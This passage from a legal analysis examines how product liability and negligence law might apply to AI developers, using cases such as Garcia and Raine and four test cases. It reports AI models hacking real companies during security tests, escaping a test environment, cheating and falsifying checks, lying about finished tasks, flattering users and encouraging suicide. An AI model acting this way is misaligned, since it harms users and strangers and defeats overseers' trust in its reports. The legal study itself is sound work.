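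The high court held that this instruction was wrong. The test applies only when everyday experience shows that a product fell below its users' "minimum safety assumptions". Drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight or lose its brakes as it leaves the dealership, but they don't know how a wheel bracket should behave in an angled collision. In a case like that, a jury must weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Soule kept her award because the mistake had probably made no difference, since both sides had tried the case on expert evidence about the design.

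If a plaintiff qualifies for the test, the manufacturer may not respond with expert evidence that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the plaintiff needs no expert to say what consumers expect. The test can apply even to a complicated product, as long as ordinary people can judge the failure. The court discussed an earlier case in which a loading-dock plate flew apart and injured a worker. Jurors who had never seen such a plate could still conclude that nobody expected it to fly apart.

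The California Court of Appeal's *Harcourt v. Tesla, Inc.* (2026) shows the danger of relying on the consumer expectations test alone. Mallory Harcourt left her key fob in her new Tesla with a door open. Her two-year-old son climbed in, put the car into gear and drove it into her, fracturing her leg and pelvis. She gave up her other claims and argued only that consumers don't expect a toddler to be able to start a car. The court agreed that this might be true but ruled against her because almost every product injury is unexpected, so surprise alone cannot prove a defect. The test also requires users to have a settled idea of how the product should protect them in that situation.

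According to the same opinion, California courts have applied the test to airbags and asbestos but not to a rare side effect of a drug, because consumers know little about how drugs work. Developers will argue that a learned goal is also an obscure side effect. That argument is persuasive when a model slightly overstates the evidence for a business plan, but much weaker when a chatbot urges a distraught teenager to kill himself, because a juror can recognize that failure without knowing anything about training.

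Critics say the test is vague and depends on uninformed opinion. Clune (2024) answers that they misrepresent the test, because courts have refined it well beyond its original form. According to NYU Law's *Product Liability Law in the Age of AI*, which describes a casebook by Mark Geistfeld, most courts now use risk-utility analysis within a framework of consumer expectations. In those courts, a plaintiff may avoid comparing designs only when the failure is flagrant.

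### Geistfeld's warranty of safe performance

Geistfeld's July 2026 article would base AI liability on consumer expectations. He reads section 402A as a *warranty*, a promise about a product's quality, that tort law imposes on the seller. A contract warranty normally protects only certain buyers, and the seller can often disclaim it, but Geistfeld's tort warranty has neither limit. The seller breaches it when the product performs more dangerously than consumers expect, whether or not the product matches its blueprint.

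This is his answer to the perfection tax. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a safety filter to catch everything, so the developer is liable only if the filter performs worse than the warning led them to expect.

Consumers often don't know how safe a product could be, a problem Geistfeld addressed in earlier work that Gregory Keating reviewed for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship. People's actual expectations are clear enough to apply when a product simply malfunctions, but the measure in a design dispute is what a well-informed consumer would expect. Such a consumer might accept the obvious danger of a motorcycle because riding one is worth it to them, but would not accept a car without airbags, even though people once bought such cars for lack of a safer choice.

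Keating admires the argument but doubts that it gives courts enough guidance, because well-informed consumers disagree about how much safety they want. AI users disagree too. Some want a model that never touches a real system without permission, while others would turn that protection off to save time. Keating also cites *Denny v. Ford Motor Co.*, about an SUV whose high, narrow build suited it to rough ground but made it unstable on slick pavement. The design passed the risk-utility test but did not meet drivers' legitimate expectations, so the two tests can lead to opposite results. It is unclear how Geistfeld's combined version would handle such a case.

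### Ramakrishnan's rule for behavior

Ramakrishnan would put the malfunction rule into negligence instead. A negligence plaintiff must normally produce evidence of carelessness before the judge will let a jury decide. Under his proposal, the model's behavior would be enough evidence if it was plainly and seriously wrong. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find for the plaintiff without expert testimony about how the developer trained or tested the model.

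He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could adopt separately or together. The first covers conduct that closely resembles human conduct and would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort like fraud. The second covers conduct that violates a clear safety expectation held by the user or third parties. It draws on *The Specific Consumer Expectations Test for Product Defects*, in which Masterman and Viscusi propose using consumers' expectations only where people have definite beliefs about what a product will do. Under either definition, a model malfunctions if it encourages a user's suicide or confirms a psychotic user's belief that his family is plotting to kill him.

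Ramakrishnan argues that such behavior is strong evidence of carelessness, because the developer either failed to take a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. He adds that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts, since most people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the developers, and outside testers depend on the developers for access. He also thinks it unfair to make a victim with a strong case pay for an investigation so that the public can learn from it.

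The weak point is the inference from misbehavior to negligence. Jurors know from experience that careful people don't drop barrels out of windows, but nobody has comparable experience of training frontier models. A developer might run every test a careful company would run and still miss a tendency that appears only in unusual situations. Ramakrishnan accepts that the inference is not conclusive. The developer can show the jury its tests, and if they were thorough, the jury can find that it took reasonable care.

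A stronger version of the rule would shift the *burden of persuasion*, which determines who loses if the jury cannot decide. If the jurors think the developer is equally likely to have been careful or careless, it wins under the basic rule, because the plaintiff still has to prove carelessness, but loses under the stronger version. The stronger version brings negligence close to strict liability for developers that are secretive or have poor records, while a developer that can document its care keeps a defense.

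Ramakrishnan wants a rule that applies whether or not anyone sold the model, so both versions would cover a model that a company uses only internally or gives away for no commercial purpose.

### Can a developer warn its way out?

AI companies publish long reports describing how their models have deceived testers, cheated or attempted blackmail. If liability depends on what people expect, these reports might protect the companies that write them.

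Known risks can defeat a malfunction claim. Such a claim infers a defect from the failure because a product ordinarily doesn't fail in that way unless it is defective. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021), a law firm's note, describes a court that refused to draw this inference where the failure was a known risk of the product. Known risks can also defeat a claim under the consumer expectations test. *Soule* recounts a 1986 case in which a woman had believed that her breast implants would last a lifetime without leaking. She lost after her surgeon and another expert testified that some failures were to be expected. By contrast, a woman who fell ill with toxic shock syndrome in 1980 could rely on the test, because the public did not yet know that tampons could cause it.

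If consumer expectations meant only what people actually expect, a developer's liability would shrink as its models became notorious for misbehaving. Courts have ways to avoid that result. *Soule* protects "legitimate" expectations, so a jury can find that people are entitled to a chatbot that won't encourage suicide even if they have read about one that did. Geistfeld's informed consumer would accept a warning about a danger that nobody can remove, such as the obvious risk of a motorcycle. The same consumer would not accept a warning in place of a cheap fix, such as a note in a car's manual that it has no airbags. Under the Third Restatement's comments on design, too, a warning does not excuse a seller that could reasonably have made the product safer.

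A warning also has to reach people and contain useful information. A user who reads "This model can make mistakes" will expect errors like a wrong date, but not an agent that breaks into a supplier's network. A 200-page technical report may describe that risk exactly, but few users will read it. The report is more likely to affect the expectations of a business that employs engineers to evaluate models before buying them. It can also hurt the developer by proving that the developer knew of the danger.

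Failure to warn is a separate ground of liability. Under section 2(c) of the Third Restatement, which CALI covers alongside the other two kinds of defect, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence makes it not reasonably safe. The plaintiff doesn't have to explain how the model acquired its tendency or propose a better way to train it, but must show that the developer knew or should have known of the risk and that a proper warning would have prevented the injury. Some courts help with the last point by presuming that people would have heeded a warning, but that presumption is hard to sustain for a user whose delusion the chatbot is encouraging.

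The duty can continue after release. Section 10 of the Third Restatement requires a later warning when a reasonable seller would give one, considering how serious the risk is and whether the seller can identify and reach the people affected. A maker of power tools may not know who owns them after ten years, but the operator of an online chatbot can put a notice on every user's screen within hours. A warning may not be enough. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court described a drug maker's duties in negligence as a continuum from a warning, to a stronger warning, to taking the drug off the market.

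### Strangers who never saw the warning

If an AI agent attacks someone's server, that person may never have used the agent or agreed to any risk. California has let bystanders bring strict liability claims since 1969, but a test based on consumers' expectations works poorly for them. In one federal case, a plaintiff sued a fertilizer manufacturer after a bomber turned its product into a weapon. The claim failed because the plaintiff could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan objects that the court considered the wrong person's expectations.

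In *Horst v. Deere Co* (2009), the Wisconsin Supreme Court followed the same approach, holding that consumers' expectations govern even when the victim is a bystander. Wisconsin's legislature later replaced that test for design claims. Applied to AI, the test would let a developer warn its customers that an agent sometimes attacks strangers, then use that warning as a defense when the strangers sue.

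Geistfeld does not think bystanders are a reason to abandon the consumer expectations test. He argues that their injuries help mark the boundary between strict product liability and negligence, and that the Third Restatement misjudges when doctrines based on consumer choice should limit liability. A warning lets buyers decide whether to accept a risk to themselves, so on this reasoning it should not count against a bystander who had no choice. But a court would still need a standard for what the bystander can demand, and Ramakrishnan's rule provides that standard more directly by including the expectations of third parties.

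Strict liability may also not cover people harmed at a distance. In *Quinn v. GE* (2026), before the Supreme Court of Maryland, General Electric described a bystander as "someone present when and where the products at issue were used", and questioned whether strict liability for a defective design extends to anyone else. The owner of a server on another continent would not meet that definition. Negligence law has no such category, but the harm must still be foreseeable.

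### Malfunctions and ordinary errors

Useful models make mistakes, and a rule that treated every harmful answer as a malfunction would bring back the perfection tax. Hecht's objection to section 3 suggests a way to separate the two. What matters is how much more often defective models produce the incident than sound ones do. If a share *q* of models in use is defective, and defective and sound models produce the incident at rates *r<sub>d</sub>* and *r<sub>s</sub>*, then the chance that a given incident came from a defective model is:

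$$P = \frac{q\,r_d}{q\,r_d + (1-q)\,r_s}$$

Suppose one model in ten is defective and all models get equal use. A sound model recommends a dangerous dose of a drug once in 10,000 answers, and a defective one does so five times in 10,000. The chance that a dangerous dose came from a defective model is then only about 36%, which is not enough to prove a defect. Now suppose a sound agent attacks a stranger's computer once in ten million tasks, and a defective agent does so once in 10,000. The chance that an attack came from a defective agent is then about 99%. Nobody has reliable figures like these for real models, but jurors can make the same comparison roughly, as they do with barrels and windows.

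The seriousness of the harm is therefore a poor guide, since a wrong dose can kill while an intrusion may lead only to a lost day of work. The product's purpose is a better guide. A general chatbot that miscalculates a dose has made a familiar sort of error, but a hospital that buys a dose calculator expects it to get doses right. Some cases will still be borderline, and California courts have disagreed even about whether consumers know what to expect from airbags in a low-speed collision.

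### Intrusion, flattery, cheating and a wrong dose

Ramakrishnan's rule makes the most difference in Case C, the intrusions during security tests, which strict liability does not cover. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, which would be a crime if a person did it. Mythos 5's conduct is harder to classify, because a person who believed the targets were simulated might lack the intent a crime requires. The victims could answer with Anthropic's own finding that its models explained away evidence that the targets were real. They could also rely on the second definition, since people clearly expect a company's test software to stay out of their computers.

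Traditional res ipsa might also work in Case C. As with Boadle's barrel, the people responsible for the models still controlled them when the harm occurred. But Irregular had built the test environment, and some courts draw an inference of negligence only against a defendant with exclusive control. A more recent Restatement formula allows the inference when that type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by a class of actors that includes the defendant.

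Ordinary flattery, which the sycophantic update in Case A produced, is not a crime, and users probably had no settled expectation of how much a chatbot would praise them. But if the update told a psychotic user that his delusions were true, both of Ramakrishnan's definitions would probably cover it, and a California court might accept the consumer expectations test. A warning claim would be strongest from April 27, when OpenAI's staff could see the problem and could have notified users with little effort, so it would mainly help people injured in the short period between then and the end of the rollback.

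Suppose a commercial coding model had learned to cheat as in Case B. If it faked a test result, the developer could say that programmers know about this fault and check for it, especially if the developer had warned them. That defense would not cover wider misconduct, such as sabotaging a database. A customer who has read that a model sometimes games its tests has not agreed to sabotage, which would be a crime if an employee did it deliberately.

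The serving faults in Case D were malfunctions in the everyday sense, but these rules add little to the patient's claim. A wrong dose is not a crime, and sound models sometimes get doses wrong too. Engineers identified the bugs, so the patient could name the flaw and bring a manufacturing claim. Section 3 would help if nobody had recorded which requests the bugs affected. The patient could then point to similar errors in other users' answers during the same weeks, which stopped after the repair.

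## Misbehavior as the result of negligence

A plaintiff can also try to prove directly that the developer was careless. This is an ordinary negligence claim, which requires proof of duty, breach, causation and damage. The court does not have to decide whether the model is a product, or whether its flaw arose in design or manufacture. Ramakrishnan considers negligence the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

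A company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people who have never dealt with it. Lawfare, an online publication about law and national security, notes that developers may therefore have to pay for physical harm or property damage if they are negligent in developing, storing or releasing their systems.

### From the model's flaw to the company's conduct

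Jurors in a negligence claim examine what people at the company did, whereas in a design claim they compare one version of a model with another. In negligence cases against carmakers, courts look at the company's policies, its release decisions and the fatality rates of its cars. The equivalent evidence about an AI developer would include the tests it ran, how its staff responded to worrying results, how securely it kept the model and why it approved the release.

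The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, has sued OpenAI partly for negligence. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to May 13, 2024, to beat Google by a day. It also alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed. Jurors could decide which account to believe without learning anything about the model's weights.

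A negligence inquiry also covers security. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), the Florida Supreme Court recognized that an organization that held anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. A developer could similarly be liable for storing a dangerous model where a thief could copy it, even if the model worked as intended.

Some scholars doubt that courts can judge whether a company took reasonable care when nobody understands how its technology works. Ramakrishnan lists Andrew Selbst, who wrote about negligence and AI in 2020, among those who see opacity as a formidable obstacle. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, writing about automated vehicles, predicted that disputes over blame would turn into costly examinations of obscure engineering failures. Ramakrishnan answers that courts decide cases about human error without first working out the neuroscience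 behind it. In a later, more optimistic article, *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can often avoid the problem by judging whether the defendant behaved reasonably.

That answer is convincing on breach, because a juror can decide whether a company should have run a test without knowing how the model works. Opacity is a bigger problem when the plaintiff must show that the test would have prevented the injury.

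### How careful is careful enough

Learned Hand's formula sets a general standard, but a developer will also point to what its competitors do. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio weather reports would have warned them about. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful precaution.

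Bryan Choi (2024) and Chinmayi Sharma (2025) suggested a professional standard of care for AI developers. According to Ramakrishnan, both modeled it on the negligence liability of doctors. Courts normally judge a doctor by the customary practice of competent doctors, which other doctors describe in testimony. A similar standard would give AI developers clearer rules than a lay jury's sense of what is reasonable. But only a few companies build frontier models, they compete intensely, and their methods change every few months. If courts followed their customs closely, a developer could defend an inadequate test by showing that its rivals' tests were no better. A professional standard would work best when a developer neglects a well-established practice, such as disconnecting a hacking test from the internet.

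Ramakrishnan also worries that trying the same facts as a product claim would draw jurors' attention away from the company's procedures. California jurors deciding a design claim weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the feasibility, cost and disadvantages of a safer design. In a negligence claim, they consider how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. The design test works well enough if the plaintiff blames a system prompt that told the model to please users, because somebody wrote that prompt. It is awkward if the plaintiff complains that the company tested too little, since jurors would have to treat "more testing" as an alternative design.

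Sometimes there is no alternative design to consider. Suppose a developer's software flags suspicious uses of a model and employees review the flags. If the reviewers overlook an obvious attack, the model may still be sound. The number of reviewers a careful company needs depends on how good the software is, so it makes little sense to judge the staffing or the software alone.

A plaintiff can often claim both design defect and negligence, but losing the design claim may defeat the negligence claim. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeals court reasoned that if a Blazer's design was not defective, the company could not have designed it negligently.

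Sharkey correctly replies that plaintiffs can cite testing and data cleaning in a product claim too, and Ramakrishnan accepts this. His concern is about emphasis and rests on a prediction about how jurors will think. Attention to procedure can also hurt victims, because a developer with an impressive testing program may persuade jurors that it was careful even though its model was dangerous. In a California design claim, the same developer would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

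### What the company had to foresee

A company is negligent only if it should have foreseen the risk. Hardly anyone could have predicted that Opus 4.7 would find and attack a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. If plaintiffs had to show that the exact behavior was foreseeable, most claims about emergent misbehavior would fail.

Courts do not usually require that the defendant could have foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the boy still won because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable.

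By that reasoning, a developer has to foresee the kind of harm but not the precise behavior. The plaintiff still has to describe the kind of harm specifically enough to suggest a precaution. "A model in a hacking test might attack a computer outside the test" is specific enough, but "an AI model might do something harmful" is too vague because it is true of every model.

Developers would now find it hard to deny several risks that are this specific. Betley and colleagues warned in February 2025 that misconduct learned in narrow training can spread, and Anthropic and Redwood Research reported that November that cheating learned in reinforcement learning can also spread. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reported on a questionnaire it had sent to AI companies. In replies that Ramakrishnan quotes, the companies described models that got around constraints, falsified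 checks on their work, lied to users about finishing tasks and took reckless measures to complete difficult ones. Two months later, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's online database.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret experiments in which models deceive or blackmail people. But a risk can be foreseeable before scientists have settled how large it is, especially if the precaution is cheap. Hand's formula can be rearranged to show how likely the harm must be before a company has to take a precaution that would prevent it:

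$$P > \frac{B}{L}$$

Suppose a model's escape from a test would cause $10 million in damage. If isolating the test costs $50,000, a careful company would isolate it once the chance of an escape exceeds 0.5%. If the only remedy is retraining that costs $5 million, the chance would have to exceed 50%. A developer can therefore cite uncertainty about how often models misbehave to justify skipping an expensive precaution, but seldom a cheap one.

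### When nobody knows how to prevent the misbehavior

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law is inadequate for frontier AI. His essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, in the magazine Noema, compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which can do great harm even when people are careful. He makes the legal argument in a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes. Jurors in a negligence case normally consider whether the defendant failed to take some precaution. Weil argues that if the misbehavior emerged in a way current science can neither predict nor prevent, nobody can name a precaution the developer should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase".

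The argument depends on economists' distinction between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but if he drives well, few judges would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. Weil thinks courts similarly don't scrutinize the decision to build and release a frontier model, so long as the developer takes the available precautions.

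Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. On either view, a plaintiff need not propose a safer way to make the drug or hit the ball. Ramakrishnan adds that society tolerates the ordinary risks of driving, but does not accept the difficulty of preventing misbehavior as an excuse for releasing a dangerous AI system.

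These precedents support the principle, but they also show how much a plaintiff would have to prove. Bessie Stone, the woman in the road, lost her case because balls had left the cricket ground only about six times in thirty years. A frontier model is useful to many people, so a jury would rarely find it too harmful for anyone to use. The Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm also allows for the possibility that judges will reject some claims that merely manufacturing a product was negligent.

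However, Weil goes too far in suggesting that nobody could name a precaution. A developer that cannot train out a tendency can still delay the model's release, offer it to fewer customers or limit what it may do. Suppose a new agent would bring the public $200 million more in benefits than the previous version, but would do $30 million of damage by attacking strangers' computers. If the developer blocked its access to outside computers, the added benefits would fall to $180 million and the damage to $3 million. A careful company would adopt the restriction because it gives up $20 million in benefits to avoid $27 million in damage.

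Suppose that blocking the agent's access would make it useless, and that the developer has no other way to reduce the damage. Since $200 million is more than $30 million, releasing the agent would still be reasonable, and the strangers would receive nothing for their losses.

Weil's argument is strongest for those strangers. *Just Strict Liability* explains that judges and scholars have for nearly a century treated strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities as a backup for cases like this, where an activity is reasonable but extraordinarily dangerous. The article objects that this lets officials apply the lenient negligence rule to whatever activities they favor. Ramakrishnan defends the lenient rule for AI, arguing that many of a model's benefits go to people who never pay the developer for them.

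Weil is also right that a negligence claim fails if nobody could have foreseen even the general kind of harm. Ramakrishnan's reply works only when the developer knew, or should have known, that a substantial risk remained. As researchers document more kinds of misbehavior, fewer developers will be able to say they didn't know.

Ramakrishnan reports finding no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's dangerous misbehavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in the Raine case. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many of the cases so far concern chatbots and suicide, a danger that companies already knew about. Lawyers also have a tactical reason to avoid the argument, since a company that says it released something it could not control invites punitive damages, an extra award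 for reckless or malicious conduct.

Lior (2024) notes in *Holding AI Accountable* that companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. But a developer may know that its model sometimes deceives people, even if the developer doesn't know why.

### Whether more care would have prevented the injury

The plaintiff must also show that the careless part of the company's conduct caused the injury. If a developer skipped a safety test, the jury has to conclude that running the test would have prevented the injury. Weil doubts that plaintiffs can prove this because AI systems are so opaque.

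The test would have had to reveal the tendency, the company would have had to act on the result, and its action would have had to prevent this particular injury. Suppose the first step had an 80% chance of happening, the second an 80% chance if the first happened, and the third a 75% chance if both did. The chance that the test would have prevented the injury is then:

$$0.80 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 0.48$$

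Each step is likely, yet the plaintiff narrowly misses the usual standard of more likely than not.

Courts can make it easier to prove that negligence caused an injury. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. The plaintiff had to show that the excess dose, and not just the drug, caused the disease, because prescribing a normal dose would not have been negligent. Judge Guido Calabresi explained that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it.

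Some courts have gone further. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not attempt to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The sailor might have drowned anyway, but the shipowner had to pay full damages. Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide breach and causation together in one verdict. Strong evidence of carelessness can therefore make a judge more willing to let the jury decide a doubtful question of causation.

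Calabresi's rule, which Ramakrishnan describes as especially favorable to plaintiffs, helps someone whose injury is exactly what the skipped test would have checked for. But the rule fits an overdose better than a skipped test, because doubling a dose raises the danger directly, while skipping a test raises it only if someone would have acted on the result. A company's record of responding to earlier warnings would help a jury decide whether anyone would have.

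Whether the model made any difference may also be in doubt. OpenAI alleges that Adam Raine had a mental illness before his conversations with ChatGPT. Expert testimony about his health would help answer that question, as it would in a case without AI. Investigators can also replay the exchange with one precaution added to see how the model's replies change, which nobody could do for the drowned sailor.

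### Models that never reach a customer

Product liability depends on a sale or other commercial distribution. Negligence law has no such requirement, so it covers models that a developer stores, lends to a tester, gives away or uses only within the company.

Internal use is an important part of the risk. Developers use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research but also to monitor other models. Ramakrishnan imagines a company that uses an unreleased model as a sales agent, which posts on message boards to attract subscribers to the company's public chatbots. The model endorses one reader's psychotic delusions about his brother, and the reader attacks the brother. Because the company never sold or distributed the model, the brother has no product liability claim, but he can sue for negligence.

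A court could try to stretch product liability to cover such cases, as some courts have already done for leased goods. But strict liability applies to everyone in a product's commercial chain, and Ramakrishnan warns that if judges ignored the commercial requirement to hold a developer liable for a model it gave away, they might also make a hobbyist liable for building a free app with it.

Negligence law also avoids some arguments about what counts as part of a product. If a company's internal monitoring model fails to detect an attack by its public chatbot, a product liability claim may depend on whether the monitor is a component of the chatbot. A jury considering negligence can decide whether the company monitored its chatbot with reasonable care without settling that question.

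### Lost money and emotional distress

Negligence law is at least as broad as product liability in all of these situations, but it mainly protects people against physical injury and property damage. A victim who loses only money can seldom recover damages without a contract or some other special relationship with the defendant.

The leading case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client's finances, and a lender who relied on it lost money. Judge Cardozo had let Donald MacPherson sue Buick without a contract, but he refused to let the lender recover for negligence. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer whose agent defrauds a stranger would be in much the same position as the accountants, even if it carelessly failed to test the agent for dishonesty.

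Emotional harm raises a similar problem. Courts allow recovery for it only in limited situations, such as when someone watches a careless driver kill a close relative. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey court denied recovery to vegetarians who suffered distress after a restaurant served them meat. Under existing rules, a child whom a chatbot drew into sexual conversations might have no negligence claim for severe distress alone. Product liability would probably not help, because courts have rarely allowed such claims under it either.

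Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for AI developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, which might make a developer liable for retiring a model that its users had grown to love. His narrower duty would cover fraud and sexual abuse, and the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

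He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, although the loss was purely financial. The majority emphasized that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behavior, that he might commit fraud. Test results showing that a model lies to achieve a goal could similarly put a developer on notice. But the duty to supervise employees is already established, and courts would have to extend it to software.

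### Care and carelessness in the four cases

Negligence is the main claim available for the intrusions during security tests in Case C, because Anthropic had neither sold nor distributed the models. Anyone running a hacking test should foresee that a model with internet access might attack a real computer. A jury could reasonably find that a careful company would have checked the internet connection before running models without their usual security safeguards. Irregular, which built the test environment, could also be liable.

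Causation would be unusually easy to prove, because isolating the environment would have prevented all four incidents. The plaintiffs would find it harder to criticize Anthropic for choosing a version of Mythos 5 trained without alignment environments, since the company had little evidence at the time that such environments helped.

The need to show damage could be the greatest obstacle to a negligence claim. If an intruder accesses a database without harming it, the owner may spend a lot of money investigating, but Ramakrishnan thinks tort law currently offers no remedy for that cost. The company whose records Opus 4.7 altered would therefore have a better claim than one that only had to investigate and secure its systems. If courts adopted Ramakrishnan's new duty, both companies could seek compensation.

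In Case A, the sycophantic update, the strongest evidence of carelessness is that OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk but no launch test measured it. OpenAI could answer that its other tests and user trial had gone well. It also began correcting the problem on the night of April 27 and acted fairly promptly from then on. The plaintiff would have to show that a test for sycophancy would have stopped the launch, which is uncertain because OpenAI went ahead despite some testers' unease. A person injured after the model encouraged a dangerous decision could satisfy the damage requirement, but someone merely embarrassed by the flattery would have no claim.

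If a commercial developer accidentally caused the spreading misconduct in Case B, whether it was negligent would depend mainly on what it did about cheating during training. Anthropic's automated classifier shows that monitoring training is feasible. A developer that ignored signs of cheating in 2026 would probably be negligent. One that looked for cheating, repaired the flawed tasks it found and limited what the model could do might not be, even if the model later sabotaged a customer's work. That customer would then be among the victims Weil worries about.

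The patient who received a wrong dose because of the serving faults in Case D would prefer a manufacturing-defect claim, which would not require proof that Anthropic was careless. If the court treated the answer as a service, the patient would need to prove negligence. The first bug lasted a month, so the jury would consider when Anthropic should have noticed it and how quickly a careful company would have fixed it. A patient harmed on the first day would have a weaker case than one harmed after weeks of complaints.

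## How courts and legislatures have classified harm from AI

Plaintiffs have sued AI companies many times since 2024, although the victims in the four test cases are mostly hypothetical. The best-known complaints allege design defect, failure to warn and negligence, but not manufacturing defect. Judges have ruled on few of them, so most of the evidence about classification comes from pleadings and proposed legislation.

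### Garcia: a defective app, but not defective ideas

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. She sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

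The judge held that the app was a product where Garcia's claims concerned faults in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report characters. The judge recognized that Garcia also objected to what the characters had said, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also allowed the negligence and failure-to-warn claims to proceed.

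Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between app and ideas "completely nonsensical". He argues that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is expression that the First Amendment protects. He would restrict product liability to physical goods.

His criticism of the distinction is persuasive for learned goals. A tendency to agree with whatever a user says is harder to classify than a missing age check, which is clearly part of an app, or a single remark about death, which is clearly expression. The tendency is a lasting property of the model, but users encounter it only through the model's words. A plaintiff would do best to prove the tendency across many conversations on different subjects, so that the claim does not depend on the content of any one message. The judge did not have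 to decide whether that would be enough. She also did not have to decide whether it mattered that the developer never wanted its characters to encourage suicide, because the developer had chosen to leave out age checks.

The judge's ruling on Google may matter more for emergent misbehavior. Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app, and the judge let her sue Google as the maker of a defective component. Goldman worries that any company supplying a model for other companies' products could become strictly liable for what those products do. But an unwanted goal usually arises in the underlying model, and a company that only builds an app on that model may be unable to detect or remove the goal.

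The parties settled in January 2026, before any trial or appeal. Other judges may find the order persuasive, but they don't have to follow it.

### Raine: "not a glitch"

Adam Raine's parents filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California court in August 2025, four months after he died at 16. They plead design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Their design claim relies on both of California's tests for a defect. They argue that an ordinary consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then encourage his suicide, and that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits.

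The parents base their safer alternative on software OpenAI was already running, so they don't have to propose a better way to train a model. ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted books and song lyrics. OpenAI's moderation system also flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but nothing ended the conversations.

In their complaint, the Raines allege that the death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of deliberate choices. They blame features including a memory that stored personal details, a human-like manner and "heightened sycophancy". They also allege that OpenAI's Model Spec was itself badly designed, because it told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests but also to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users what they meant. The usual argument about a behavior specification is that the model departed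 from it, which would be a manufacturing-defect claim.

Plaintiffs have good reasons to describe unwanted outputs as design choices. A glitch sounds like a manufacturing defect, which California judges have been reluctant to find in a trait that every copy shares. A deliberate choice makes the danger look foreseeable, as most states require for a design claim, and supports punitive damages. It also keeps the claim within what *Garcia* permits, since a memory feature is part of an app even if a sentence about death is an idea. Plaintiffs also avoid having to trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming, which the National Law Review, a legal news site, notes that nobody can do. Jurors can understand a decision to turn memory on by default much more easily than a pattern in the model's weights.

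But intent is not part of a design claim, so plaintiffs who allege it are trying to prove more than they need to. The evidence may not support it, either. On sycophancy, the Raines quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become overly supportive, but that admission was about the update in Case A, which OpenAI released two weeks after Adam's death. The company discouraged sycophancy in its Model Spec and withdrew the update within days. It would be more accurate to say that OpenAI deliberately chose its reward signals but did not want the result, and in principle that is enough for a design claim.

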